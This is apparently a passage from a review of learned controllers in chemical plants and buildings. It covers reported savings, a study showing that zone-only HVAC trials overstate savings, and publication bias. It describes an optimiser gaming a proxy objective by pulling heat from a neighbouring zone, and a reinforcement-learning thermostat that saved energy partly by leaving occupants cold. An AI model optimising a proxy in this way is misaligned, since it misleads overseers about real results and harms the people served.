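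According to the article, Yokogawa's method needs no predefined model, but the company trained the controllers in a detailed simulator of the plant, so errors in the simulator could affect what they learned. Yokogawa introduced the controllers one subsection at a time and left the existing interlocks in place.

Engineer Live reports preliminary savings of 10–15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power. It doesn't say who measured them, over what period or against what baseline. It also gives no figures for the purity of the treated gas. Purity is the first thing to check, because a plant can save steam by cleaning its gas less thoroughly.

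The German chemical company Evonik uses learned models more cautiously at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. The models learn from more than a million simulations that engineers ran in advance, and they recommend operating conditions within seconds. Chemical Processing reports that operators review the recommendations before changing anything, although Evonik is working on sending the recommendations to the control system automatically.

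In plant records, operators' habits influence which settings occur together. Training on simulations avoids this problem, and the models can also cover conditions that the plant has never run in, but they reproduce any errors in the simulations. Evonik says the models have agreed closely with actual operating data.

Operators use one of the models for advice on running a distillation column that separates 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons. Evonik's researchers report that average daily steam use was 6% lower after operators got a dashboard based on the model in late 2024, and that the product stayed within its specifications. Because it covers product quality, this report is more informative than the one from Fadhili. However, steam use also falls when a column processes less feed, and the magazine doesn't say whether the 6% figure was adjusted for that.

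### Heat borrowed from the room next door

Field trials of advanced controllers in buildings often report large savings, but some of those savings may be an artifact of measuring only part of the building. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) examines trials that control a few rooms and count only those rooms' energy. It cites a review of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of a building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing in from the rest.

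Khabbazi and Kircher simulate a small heated building in which the controller runs one zone and ordinary thermostats run the other. For each degree of temperature difference, 45 watts pass through the controlled zone's outside walls and 90 watts pass through its inside walls. If the controller keeps its zone 1°C cooler, the effects once temperatures settle are:

- The zone loses 45 watts less to the outdoors.
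- It gains 90 watts more from its neighbour.
- Its own heating therefore drops by 135 watts.
- The neighbour's heating rises by 90 watts to replace the heat it lost.

The building saves 45 watts, but the meter for the controlled zone shows a saving of 135. In the full simulation of five cold days, the zone's heating bill fell by $1.83, from $10.17 to $8.34. The neighbour's bill rose by $1.21, so the building saved only $0.62.

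When energy prices change slowly and are the same throughout the building, the overestimate divided by the true saving equals

(heat conductance to the neighbour) / (heat conductance to the outdoors)

which is 90/45 = 2 here. For a room with no outside wall, floor or roof, the denominator is zero and the whole apparent saving is false.

The zone's energy use is a proxy for the building's. An optimiser that minimises it is rewarded for drawing heat from a neighbouring zone, because its objective does not count that heat. Accurate meters and a perfect model of the zone would not fix this. The remedy is to count the whole building's energy use or correct for the heat flow. Khabbazi and Kircher show how to make that correction from room temperatures and estimates of how easily heat passes between the zones.

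Their result doesn't show how much the 46 trials overestimated, since that depends on each building's walls. It also doesn't apply to the 34 trials that controlled a whole building.

### A house that saved energy and got colder

Of these deployments, the one in an Indiana house comes closest to a documented case of a learned controller improving one quantity while giving people less of what they wanted. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers that adjusted a heat pump's thermostat, running each for a month while people lived in the house.

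The reinforcement-learning controller cut energy use by 20.9% compared with a constant setting, after a correction for the weather (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%). The model predictive controller cut it by 18.1% (4.4% to 30.9%). The intervals are too wide to tell from this trial which controller saves more.

The MPC kept the occupants acceptably comfortable. The reinforcement-learning controller kept the house cooler, and the occupants reported discomfort three times, once soon after it started and twice about halfway through the month. Some of its saving therefore came from heating the house less. As a rough guide, if it is −2°C outside and 20°C inside, keeping the house 1°C cooler reduces the heat it loses by about 4.5%.

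This is not a clean example of Goodhart's law, because the controller's objective included a penalty for missing the desired temperature. The penalty may have been too weak, in which case the written objective was at fault. Mulayim and colleagues also report trouble with starting the controller safely and mismatches between its model and the real house, which point to prediction error. Either way, the energy figure alone would have looked like a success. The problem came to light because the occupants felt cold and could report it.

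### How much the absence of reported failures is worth

None of the other deployment reports describes a controller that met its target while the physical result got worse. This is only weak evidence that such failures don't happen.

A plant that relies on a proxy may have no instrument that would reveal the failure. The coal trials also lasted only an hour or two, and the chiller trials three months, but furnace tubes and heat exchangers wear out over years. If a tube fails two years after the plant installs a new controller, engineers may reasonably blame the fuel or the tube's age.

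Publication also favours successful trials. Developers and owners wrote or supplied most of the results, and they have little reason to publicise a trial that they stopped early. Steege and colleagues did report cancelling a trial at their waste incinerator, but the same paper described a version that worked. Luo and colleagues also reported problems, including conflicting limits and models whose predictions did not respond to control actions, but their paper's main result was a saving.

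A hypothetical example shows how much the chance of a failure being published matters. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether learned controllers worsen the physical result in 20% of plants or in 2%. Ten plants have installed them, and no one has published a report of a failure.

| | Chance of no reports if 20% fail | Chance of no reports if 2% fail | How strongly the silence favours 2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
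| Every failure becomes public | 11% | 82% | 7.6 to 1 |
| One failure in ten becomes public | 82% | 98% | 1.2 to 1 |

Ten plants with no reported failures would be fairly reassuring if nearly every failure became public. If only one in ten does, an engineer who initially considered the two failure rates equally likely should now put the probability of the lower rate at about 55%.
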